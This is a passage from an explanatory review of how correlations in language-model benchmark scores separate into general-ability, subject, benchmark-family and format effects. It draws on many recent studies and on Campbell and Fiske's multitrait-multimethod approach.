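The last rows are weaker evidence than they look, because six models can differ along at most five dimensions after centring. The first two components would therefore account for at least 40% of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. The recovery of hidden scores is better evidence. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could use a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict the rest of its public scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

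They kept only one version of each benchmark, because near-duplicates would have made prediction too easy. Their general factor is therefore not just a result of counting the same test several times. However, this choice also removed many of the within-family pairs needed to study the family effect.

Their second component separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search. Four of the five models at the coding end are versions of Claude. Claude models also lie at the opposite end from difficult mathematics in Epoch's analysis, though the two analyses share some public scores. The variation left after the general factor seems to depend on the kind of task and on the developer.

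#### General and benchmark-specific factors

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, came closer to testing for a family effect. They used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which by then had six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on a general factor *g* and a factor *s* for the benchmark that contains the question:

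log-odds of a correct answer = *a*·*g* + *c*·*s* − *b*

Here *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* and *c* set how much each factor matters to it. Hardy and colleagues tested the structures on held-back answers using AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A general factor alone reached 0.90, and adding the benchmark factors raised this to 0.95, so questions from the same benchmark have something in common beyond general ability.

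It is less clear what the benchmark factors represent. Most of the six benchmarks concentrate on one skill, such as mathematics or following instructions, so a benchmark factor could reflect the skill, the format or the family. BIG-Bench Hard is more informative because its tasks are varied. Its factor had almost no relationship with model size or any type of post-training that Hardy and colleagues examined, and they concluded that progress on the benchmark came from the general factor. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fit well. Benchmark labels accounted for only part of the agreement in scores that general ability did not explain.

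### The same subject in different families

A direct test of the family effect would cover the same subjects in each of several benchmark families. For example, it could use a history test and a chemistry test from each of two families. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed this kind of design in 1959, with each of several traits measured by each of several methods.

The closest study so far is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. For ability benchmarks, model rankings agreed about as well between benchmarks of different concepts as between benchmarks of the same concept, except for summarisation. The result held for models from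 before and after October 2024.

For one subject, bias, Desai and colleagues found almost exactly the pattern in Wu and colleagues' example. Several of their benchmarks measure both gender bias and racial bias. Gender and racial bias scores from the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks.

However, these benchmarks define bias very differently. BBQ, for example, might tell the model only that Maria and John go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Part of DecodingTrust has the model predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and measures how its predictions differ by race and gender. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without any failure to generalise. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ agreed better with reasoning tests than with other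 bias tests, so this accuracy score may not mainly measure bias.

They then compared the effects of concept and score format on the correlations between tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers judged by another language model. In a regression, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they used only two formats, judged answers and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept effect disappeared.

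This is weaker evidence for a format effect than it seems, because nearly all the judged tests in this comparison are tests of refusal, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the subject. Multiple choice and exact match, the formats that dominate MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, were much harder to tell apart. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the general factor, which they acknowledge could hide differences between concepts.

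#### Close comparisons with few models

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares tests that are much closer in subject. It covers two cybersecurity families, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both include tests of rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. Across the same 10 models, Kendall's tau was only 0.29 between the two vulnerability tests and 0.24 between the two attacker tests. Yet in a PCA of the accuracy scores, the first component explained 95% of the variance. Tests can therefore share a strong general factor and still rank particular models quite differently. The two families used incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, which may account for much of the disagreement.

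*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) tests that kind of explanation more directly. GSO and SWE-fficiency both measure how well an AI agent speeds up existing code, and eight submissions appear on both. Their official rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.452. Rescoring the same SWE-fficiency results with a rule like GSO's raised the correlation to 0.762. Eight submissions are too few for precise figures, but much of the apparent failure to generalise here came from the difference in scoring rules.

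Questions on the same topic can also test different skills. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a search tool that finds questions on a chosen topic in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. They ranked eight models on an established test for a topic, then on questions the tool had found elsewhere, and allowed for the extra noise in small sets of questions. Some rankings stayed similar and others partly reversed. On Hinduism, models near the top of a BIG-bench test could fall almost to the bottom on questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text. But one BIG-bench question is about which gods are associated with a flying elephant, while the HellaSwag example continues a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism. The first question requires knowledge of the religion, which may hardly matter for the second.

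Other tests of the same broad subject agree well with each other. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 benchmarks across 11 models and calculated each benchmark's average tau with the others in its subject area. The averages ranged from 0.52 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 0.79 for the science test ARC and the graduate-level test SuperGPQA.

These tau values are high, but the general factor probably accounts for much of them. Qian and colleagues placed EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, in the same area as SuperGPQA and two instruction-following tests. Its average tau was 0.75, about as high as for the better mathematics tests. They did not compare benchmarks across areas, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the agreement came from a shared subject.

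### Agreement on single questions

Two models can both score 70% on a test while failing different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On HELM's MMLU questions, pairs from a set of 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

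Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute to this, because accurate models would agree on correct answers that are marked wrong. Some questions also have a tempting wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

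Because language models share mistakes, the rows of a score matrix are not independent. Two of Meta's Llama models on HELM gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, so together they provide little more evidence than one model would. A correlation across 1,147 models, many of them variants of one another, is much less precise than a correlation across 1,147 independent models would be.

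*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found a separate pattern that is closer to the family effect. Correlations between models' results on different questions are not random, and similarity of meaning between the questions helps to explain them. This is some evidence that content matters.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the strongest pattern across 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Without one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, only a slight pattern remained. Wu and colleagues' set includes GPT-2, which is weaker still, so a similar preference could have affected their MMLU scores. It would raise correlations between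 subjects only if the same letters were correct unusually often in both subjects.

### The datasets side by side

The table below lists the main results. Wolfram, Hardy and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all used data from the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their findings are not fully independent.

| Source and data | Grouping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfram: 1,147 Hugging Face models, about 50 tests | Benchmark family | MATH tests form a block but do not agree especially with mathematical BIG-Bench Hard tests |
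| Wolfram: about 75 HELM models | Benchmark family | Blocks for mathematics and translation, none for LegalBench; abstract algebra stands apart |
| Epoch AI: 15 or 17 benchmarks | Subject | Median rho of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them |
| Epoch AI: benchmarks created since 2023 | None (PCA) | First component holds about half the variance; a borderline second one separates Claude models |
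| Zeng and Papailiopoulos: 84 models, 133 benchmarks | None; one version of each benchmark | Two factors best recover hidden scores |
| Hardy and colleagues: over 4,000 models, six benchmarks | Benchmark | General factor plus benchmark factors; labels explain only part of the remaining agreement |
| Desai and colleagues: 53 models, 48 benchmarks | Concept, format and, for bias, benchmark | Ability tests agree about as well across concepts as within them; bias tests agree more within a benchmark |
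| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*: 10 models | Same task, two families | Tau of 0.29 and 0.24 |
| *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*: eight submissions | Same skill, two families | Rho of 0.452, or 0.762 with similar scoring |
| Diddee and colleagues: eight models | Same topic, different benchmarks | Some rankings hold and others partly reverse |
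| Qian and colleagues: 11 models, 15 benchmarks | Subject | Average tau of 0.52 to 0.79 within a subject area |
| Kim and colleagues: 349 Hugging Face and 71 HELM models | Pairs of models on single questions | Same wrong answer 42% and 60% of the time when both are wrong |

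## What can a correlation across models show about transfer within a model?

In some of these collections, scores correlate more strongly within a benchmark family than across families. This pattern describes differences between models, not transfer within a model, and breaking a score into parts shows that those differences are only loosely connected to transfer.

### The parts of a score

Take a large group of models and standardise their scores, so that each test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then write each score as a sum of four parts:

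score = general ability + subject + family + noise

A model's general ability contributes equally to all its scores. Its subject part is the same on history tests from every publisher, and its family part is the same on MMLU tests in every subject. Noise differs from test to test and includes luck with the questions. If the parts are independent, their variances (*g*, *s*, *f* and *e*) add up to 1, and each variance is that part's share of the variation in scores.

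For standardised scores, Pearson's r is the average, over all models, of one score multiplied by the other. For MMLU history and MMLU chemistry, this means multiplying two sums of four parts, which gives 16 products. Fourteen of them pair independent parts, such as general ability and the history part, and average to zero. The other two are general ability times itself and the MMLU part times itself, which average *g* and *f*. The same reasoning gives the correlation for each kind of pair:

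- different subjects in one family: r = *g* + *f*
- one subject in two families: r = *g* + *s*
- different subjects in different families: r = *g*

Suppose that general ability accounts for 0.60 of the variance in scores, subject for 0.05, family for 0.20 and noise for 0.15. MMLU history then correlates at 0.80 with MMLU chemistry but only 0.65 with a history test from another family, which is the pattern Wu and colleagues described. Spearman's rho would be almost the same (0.79 and 0.63) if the scores followed a normal distribution.

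Subtracting one correlation from the other removes *g* and leaves *f* − *s*, here 0.15. This gap shows how much family variance exceeds subject variance, but not how large either is. All three rows below produce the same two correlations.

| General | Subject | Family | Noise | Different subjects, one family | One subject, two families | Different subjects and families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
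| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

In the middle row, being good at history in particular doesn't affect any score, while in the bottom row subject accounts for a fifth of the variance. Only the last column distinguishes the three cases. Wu and colleagues had almost no cross-family pairs that shared a subject, so they mainly compared pairs from the same family with pairs that differed in both family and subject. That comparison can estimate *f*, but it leaves *s* almost unknown.

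We also can't infer the cause of *f* from its size. Poor transfer is one possible cause. If some developers train more than others on MMLU-style questions, and the gains don't carry over to other tests of the same subjects, *f* will be large. But it will also be large if one family tests memory and the other tests puzzle-solving, or if some models handle one family's answer format badly.

Post-training seems to contribute to the variation specific to some benchmarks. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, models with a chat template or instruction fine-tuning scored 1.82 higher on the factor specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following. They scored 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, though that estimate was less stable. These are associations between released models, which may also differ in other ways.

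Even *g* has more than one possible explanation. Some models could score higher across all subjects because learning about one subject improved their answers in the others, or because they read more about every subject separately. Either effect would appear in *g*. Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size. He reviews Ryan Burnell and colleagues' analysis of 29 models, in which the factor that explained the most variance correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

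### Correlation without transfer, and transfer without correlation

Suppose practice on history questions improves only a model's history score, and practice on chemistry questions improves only its chemistry score. Five developers with different budgets each train one model, and they buy one, two, three, four and five units of practice material for each subject. Each unit adds eight points to the relevant score, which starts at 40%. The five models score 48%, 56%, 64%, 72% and 80% on history and the same on chemistry, so the correlation between the two scores across models is 1, even though nothing transfers between the subjects within any model.

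Now imagine five models whose scores range from 51% to 55% on both a history test and a chemistry test, with a correlation of 0 between the two sets of scores. All five developers add the same history course to their training, and everything the models learn from it is equally useful in chemistry, so every model gains 20 points on both tests. Transfer is complete, but no model has changed rank on either test, and the correlation is still 0.

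Reading is a less artificial example. Nearly every benchmark requires it, and a model that learned to read from novels can use the skill on chemistry questions. But a correlation across models reflects only differences between models, and recent models differ so little in basic reading ability that it can hardly affect the correlation between two tests.

Neither example shows that real correlations are unrelated to transfer. If training in one subject helps in another, and developers provide different amounts of that training, scores in the two subjects will tend to rise together. But scores rising together does not establish transfer, because too many other differences between models have the same effect. Researchers have calculated partial correlations by following one model through its training, which removes the differences between developers (see "Does training on one set of questions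 improve answers to related ones?").

### How the choice of tests and models changes the gap

The family gap can also change, or appear from nowhere, because of the tests and models that researchers happen to include.

Noise lowers correlations. If a test's reliability is the share of its variance that is not noise, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose that, without noise, all three tests in the history and chemistry example would correlate at 0.90, so there is no family effect. The two MMLU tests are long and have a reliability of 0.90, while the outside history test is short and has a reliability of 0.60. The observed correlations will then be 0.81 within MMLU and 0.66 between the history tests. The short length of the outside test produces this entire gap, which is almost exactly the same size as the gap in the first example.

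Reliability depends on the models as well as the test. On 100 questions, a model that would get 70% right in the long run has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the test's reliability is about 0.91. If the models are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability falls to about 0.54. Reliability also falls when a test becomes so easy that most models score near the top. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the best model barely beat the median one.

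Correlations across models depend on the range of models tested, even when noise stays the same. In the table below, the subject, family and noise variances are the same as in the first example (0.05, 0.20 and 0.15), and only how much the models differ in general ability changes.

| Variance of general ability | Different subjects, one family | One subject, two families | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (similar models) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
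| 0.60 (first example) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 1.80 (very different models) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

Adding GPT-2 to a study of only the leading models would thus turn low correlations into high ones and narrow the gap, even if all the models transfer what they learn equally well. It is therefore risky to compare the size of the family effect across studies, or to treat a wider gap among newer models as a sign that generalisation is getting worse.

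Models in a sample often differ greatly because they were released over a wide range of dates. Suppose that half the models are old and average 30% on two tests, while the other half are new and average 80%. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and are uncorrelated between the two tests. Across all the models, Pearson's r is 0.96. Spearman's rho is lower, about 0.75, because it does not depend on the size of the jump between generations, but it is still high even though the tests have nothing in common except that newer models do better on both. Analysing each period separately, as Desai and colleagues did in one of their checks, is a simple way to reduce the problem.

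Selection also affects which models reach these datasets. Kearns points out that commercial developers may release only the models that did well in their internal tests, and that the set of available models changes quickly. A sample of language models has no stable population to represent, unlike a sample of a country's adults.

Finally, correlations that share a test are not independent, because one test with an odd scoring rule can distort every pair it belongs to. Wu and colleagues treated them as independent in their significance test. Desai and colleagues instead used a partial Mantel test, which shuffles the labels of whole benchmarks, so that all the correlations involving one benchmark move together, and measures how often chance produces a relationship as strong as the observed one.

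Related models are not independent either, so Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families at random, keeping related models together. Neither method removes confounds, though. If all the tests of one subject also share a format, shuffling can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the format.

### Crossing subjects with families

Psychologists met the same difficulty long before language models existed. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of what it measures and how it measures it. Two tests can agree because of either, which is why their design crosses traits with methods. With subjects as the traits and benchmark families as the methods, the variances from the first example give this matrix:

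| | MMLU history | MMLU chemistry | Other history | Other chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU history | (0.85) | | | |
| MMLU chemistry | 0.80 | (0.85) | | |
| Other history | 0.65 | 0.60 | (0.85) | |
| Other chemistry | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, or how well each test would correlate with a new version of itself. They are the highest correlations we could reasonably expect, so 0.65 for the two history tests is closer to the maximum than it may look.

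Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. They should correlate more than tests that share neither trait nor method, and also more than tests of different traits by the same method. Lastly, the pattern of correlations between traits should be the same whichever methods are used. Meeting the first is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. Both contribute to construct validity. For language model benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters (2025)* defines this as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure.

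The invented history tests correlate at 0.65, which is well above zero and slightly more than the 0.60 for pairs with nothing in common. They fail the third requirement because history and chemistry correlate at 0.80 within a family. Two subjects are too few to check the fourth.

Campbell and Fiske estimated the effect of method from the difference between same-method and different-method correlations, provided the tests are about equally reliable. In their invented example, two traits correlated at 0.51 when measured by the same method and 0.22 when measured by different methods, a difference of 0.29. One of those traits correlated with itself at 0.57 across the two methods, which is 0.35 higher than 0.22 and suggests a trait effect of that size. Marsh et al. describe an extension of this approach that uses latent correlations, which allow for the noise in each test.

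Strong method effects are normal in tests of people. In a 1934 study, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same children's honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Noise explains part of this gap, since the word-association test had a reliability of just 0.28, but correcting for noise raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27 and raises the 0.74 to about 0.91. In an experiment on laboratory animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with another apparatus.

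These results made psychologists doubt the measurements, but didn't show that courteous children failed to be courteous in new situations. A family effect in benchmark scores could likewise come from the measurements, though it would also appear if a model had learned only how to do well on one family of benchmarks.

It isn't always clear which feature is the trait and which is the method. Campbell and Fiske examined old results on "social intelligence" and "mental alertness", each measured by memory, comprehension and vocabulary tests. The social intelligence subtests correlated at no more than 0.31, so it did not look like a distinct trait. But when they treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity in the same data. Similarly, an apparent family effect between MMLU and BIG-Bench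 Hard could be relabelled as an effect of skill, with recall and puzzle-solving as the traits.

A real matrix for language models would also need tests of similar length and difficulty. Desai and colleagues could not build a complete matrix from existing benchmarks, because benchmark makers do not vary concept and method systematically.

### Estimating abilities from single questions

Other researchers have tried to separate the parts of a score statistically, using models' answers to individual questions. Many use item response theory, which the Epoch Capabilities Index applies to whole benchmarks. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe two common forms of the same curve for single questions. In the simpler form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty.

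A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a model with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance. The other form multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by the question's discrimination, which corresponds to α in Epoch's formula. With a discrimination of 2, the same two models would have chances of 88% and 12%.

Truong and colleagues estimated abilities for 6,612 checkpoints (saved stages of models' training) on ten benchmarks. They report that a model's ability on one benchmark can predict its performance on another that measures the same thing. This is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show transfer, where one kind of training improves another kind of performance. Differences in general ability between models would be enough to make many such predictions work.

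Desai and colleagues used the simpler form to test whether pairs of benchmarks measure different abilities, comparing predictions based on one shared ability with predictions based on a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities improved AUC by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for mixed pairs. A reasoning test and a knowledge test therefore had about as much in common as two reasoning tests did. Separate abilities improved AUC by 0.062 when refusal of harmful requests was paired with over-refusal (refusing harmless ones), which shows that the method can detect a distinction where there is one.

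#### BenchMIRT

Multidimensional item response theory gives each model scores for several abilities and lets every question depend on all of them to different degrees. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies this method to answers from 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks cover general reasoning and include MMLU-Pro, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. The other ten come from the safety tests Ai2 uses for its Olmo 3 models.

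The researchers used no information about what each benchmark was for. Their analysis produced two main dimensions, which they identified as safety and general reasoning, and produced the same two when they repeated it from scratch. Because the repeat used the same answers, it shows that the calculation is stable, but not that other models or benchmarks would give the same result.

All ten safety tests came from one collection, so the safety dimension might have been an effect of the collection. Two tests that didn't fit the dimension count against this. BBQ, which tests social bias, followed general reasoning much more closely than it followed the safety dimension, which agrees with what Desai and colleagues found. WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer, was also more closely related to reasoning, but models that reasoned better scored lower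 because the benchmark counts refusing or failing to provide the knowledge as the desired response.

Questions within one benchmark could also differ. WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse. The harmful requests were more closely associated with safety, and the harmless ones with reasoning. A single benchmark score hides this difference, and correlations based on that score reflect both kinds of request.

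BenchMIRT does not show whether family matters more than subject, because its two dimensions are too few to represent history, chemistry, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard separately. Most subject and family effects would remain as unexplained variation. Adding dimensions would not necessarily help, because the method does not identify what each one represents. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), for example, found that one dimension was not enough to explain models' answers on HarmBench, a test of whether they comply with harmful requests, but could not identify what the additional dimensions represented.

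### Commonsense tests after removing general ability

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked whether commonsense benchmarks predict anything beyond general ability. They tested 23 models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used scores on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA, Physical IQA and a revised version of each to predict scores on eight other tests that require unstated everyday knowledge, such as detecting sarcasm or understanding an indirect request. All the tests were multiple choice and scored answers by their probability, so large differences in format cannot explain weak correlations.

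High commonsense scores went with high scores mainly on two tasks: False Beliefs, which tests whether a model can follow a character's false beliefs, and TRIP, which tests whether it can tell if a sequence of physical actions is plausible. The correlations were weak for several other tasks and negative for some.

Gevers and Daelemans then calculated partial correlations. They converted the scores to ranks, removed the variation they could predict from a model's size, family and results on three control benchmarks that do not test common sense, and correlated what was left. None of these correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for testing many pairs.

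That is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure only general ability. With 23 models and so many controls, a partial correlation would have to be around 0.5 to reach the usual significance threshold, even before the correction. Some tasks were also very short. One had 31 questions, so luck alone could move a typical score by nine points. If common sense is part of general ability, controlling for general ability also removes some of what the study was meant to detect.

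Gevers and Daelemans got a more positive result from a different check. They predicted each model family's scores from the other five families, first using only model size and the control benchmarks, then adding commonsense scores. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the mean. Adding commonsense scores raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for accuracy on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. Commonsense scores therefore seem to contain some information that general ability does not, at least for these two tasks. Because there were only six model families, they treat the figures as descriptive.

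The subject of a benchmark was a poor guide to what it predicted. Overall, matched pairs, such as Social IQA with social tasks or Physical IQA with physical tasks, correlated less than mismatched ones. Either *s* in the equation was too small to detect in this dataset, or the labels did not describe the skills that the tests required.

Rewording a benchmark could matter more. WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with False Beliefs, but its paraphrased version, WinoWhat, correlated at only 0.35. The other revised benchmarks mostly ranked models as the originals did.

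### Skills that cut across benchmark families

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with named skills instead of looking for unlabelled dimensions. They asked a language model to list the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MuSR and IFEval, then grouped similar answers into 100 skills. One skill, using the quadratic formula, covers 451 questions, including 429 from MATH and 20 from GPQA. They then used the answers of 3,811 models to estimate how well each model had mastered each skill. Human annotators accepted about 84% of a sample of the links between questions and skills.

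Arda and colleagues tested whether these estimates measured anything more specific than a model's overall strength. They correlated estimated mastery of each skill with accuracy on new questions that required it, after removing the effect of increasingly detailed scores.

| What they removed | Average partial correlation | After shuffling questions among skills within each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
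| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

Shuffling destroys the skills but keeps each question in its benchmark, so the shuffled figure of 0.22 shows that much of what remained after removing overall strength depended on which benchmark a question came from. The 0.135 in the next row shows that the skills also captured differences within benchmarks. But these differences mostly followed the benchmarks' own subtasks, and once the subtask differences were removed, skills that cut across subtasks captured almost nothing.

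Family and subject overlap here too, so the apparent support for a family effect could reflect subject instead. MATH tests mathematics and IFEval tests instruction following, so removing a model's accuracy on each benchmark also removes much of its ability in that subject. The average also covers only the 41 skills with at least ten new questions.

#### Predicting whole families

Arda and colleagues also tested the method on benchmark families it had not seen. They fitted it to answers from MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, then used it to predict answers on MuSR and IFEval. The AUC was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. They also used the predictions to choose which of the 3,811 models should answer each question:

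| Test | Random model | Strongest model on the other benchmarks | Model chosen by skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 41.5% | 46.7% | 47.0% |
| IFEval | 43.7% | 73.1% | 41.0% |

Arda and colleagues count MuSR as a success because its skills overlap with those in BIG-Bench Hard. But choosing a model by skill was only 0.3 points better than always using the strongest model, well within the margin of error for 756 questions. On IFEval, the method did worse than picking a model at random. Fourteen of the 62 skills that IFEval requires appeared in none of the questions used for fitting, but this cannot fully explain the result, because about three quarters of IFEval's questions required only skills that did appear.

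The IFEval result shows a failure of the method for predicting language models' answers, not a failure of the models to generalise. The method has to estimate the difficulty of each new question from its text, and a rule learned from mathematics and logic problems may be useless for a request to write a post in lowercase. The strongest model on the other three benchmarks got 73.1% of the IFEval questions right, far above the average model, so general ability carried over to the unfamiliar family.

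#### Skills that occur together

The same estimates show why even a detailed pattern of correlations is not evidence of transfer. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules, but only 52 of the 167 that had mastered divisibility rules had mastered dice rolls. This asymmetry could arise because models learn divisibility first and build on it, but it would also appear if the two skills were unrelated in training and dice problems were harder, so that only the stronger models could solve them.

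Arda and colleagues found 1,031 links of this kind among the 100 skills, compared with at most 51 when they randomly shuffled which models had each skill. How common each skill is therefore does not explain the links. But when they analysed Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi models separately, any two families shared only 9% to 31% of their combined links. If most links reflected a fixed order in which models must learn skills, more of them should have appeared in every family, although the smaller samples would hide some. Arda and colleagues write that showing that one skill depends on another would require training models on one and measuring the effect on the other.

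## How much does the form of the question matter?

The effect of question format can't be separated from that of benchmark family in Wu and colleagues' data. Other researchers have isolated the effect of format by asking models the same questions in several formats. Changing the format often moves a model's score by ten points or more. But it affects a rank correlation only if it also changes the order of the models, which it does less consistently.

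### One fact in three forms

Suppose a test asks about the fact that the chemical symbol for tungsten is W.

| Format | Question | Chance of a correct guess | What it requires besides the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? (A) Tu (B) W (C) Tg (D) Tn | 25% | Comparing the options and giving the right letter |
| True or false | The chemical symbol for tungsten is W. | 50% | Judging a statement without leaning towards "true" or "false" |
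| Free response | What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | Near 0% | Recalling the symbol and writing it in a form the scorer accepts |

Partial knowledge also helps more in some formats than in others. A model that knows only that the symbol for tungsten looks nothing like the English name could choose W from a list by elimination, but could not produce it without the list.

If a model knows a share *K* of the answers and guesses at random among *n* options on the rest, then

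expected score = *K* + (1 − *K*)/*n*

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would average 60% in free response, 70% with four options and 80% on true-or-false questions. One that knows 50% would average 50%, 62.5% and 75%, so the first model has the higher average in every format. Random guessing adds luck to the scores, which slightly lowers the correlation between tests in the same format rather than raising it.

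### How a shared format can make scores agree

A shared format raises the correlation between two tests only if some models handle it better than others. Suppose two models each know 70% of the answers in history and in chemistry and guess the rest, so each should score 77.5% on four-option questions. If the scoring software can't read one model's answers a fifth of the time, that model scores only 62% in both subjects. Across many models, such differences make scores on the two multiple-choice tests correlate more with each other than with scores on a free-response history test.

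Models can differ in this way because they prefer certain letters, follow instructions less reliably, or were trained on prompts laid out differently from the test's. The same benchmark can also rank models differently under another set-up. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's for three models that both projects had tested. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four that scored free-form answers by exact match. They attributed the disagreement to formatting, because HELM's prompts had included worked examples and theirs had not. Three models are too few for a reliable estimate, but differences in what the models know can't explain why their ranking changed between two runs of the same test.

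Their data also include a multiple-choice version of SGBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. This version ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like free-response tests of refusal did.

### The same questions in different formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice collections, including MMLU. They used language models to rewrite each question in true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open form, with three wordings per format. They counted a question as solved in a given format if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

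GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. This contrast exaggerates its inconsistency, because guessing on the true-or-false versions would be enough to solve half the questions in at least one format. The open versions are a better starting point, since guessing hardly helps on them. GLM4-9B solved 26.6% of the questions in open form, and it solved fewer than half of those in all three other formats too. Some of the failures are due to faulty rewriting, as human annotators judged that only about 92% of a sample of rewrites kept the original answer.

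Liu and colleagues then trained the model on separate questions. In one version all the training examples were multiple choice. In the other, 30% of the questions appeared in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. Both versions used the same number of examples.

| Share of new questions solved | Before training | After multiple-choice training | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
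| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| True or false | 62.6% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | 22.6% | 28.0% |
| Open | 26.6% | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| All four formats | 12.1% | 12.1% | 17.0% |

Multiple-choice practice added 5.5 points to the multiple-choice score and nothing to the open score. On BIG-Bench Hard, which was not in the training data, it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tasks from 54.3% to 56.0% and lowered it on open tasks from 23.4% to 22.3%. If some developers give their models more of this practice than others, scores on multiple-choice tests will tend to be correlated across models, whatever the tests' subjects. The effect may be weaker in larger models. GLM4-32B answered 26.0% of the questions correctly in all four formats before this training, though partly because it knew more of the answers.

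#### Scores and rankings

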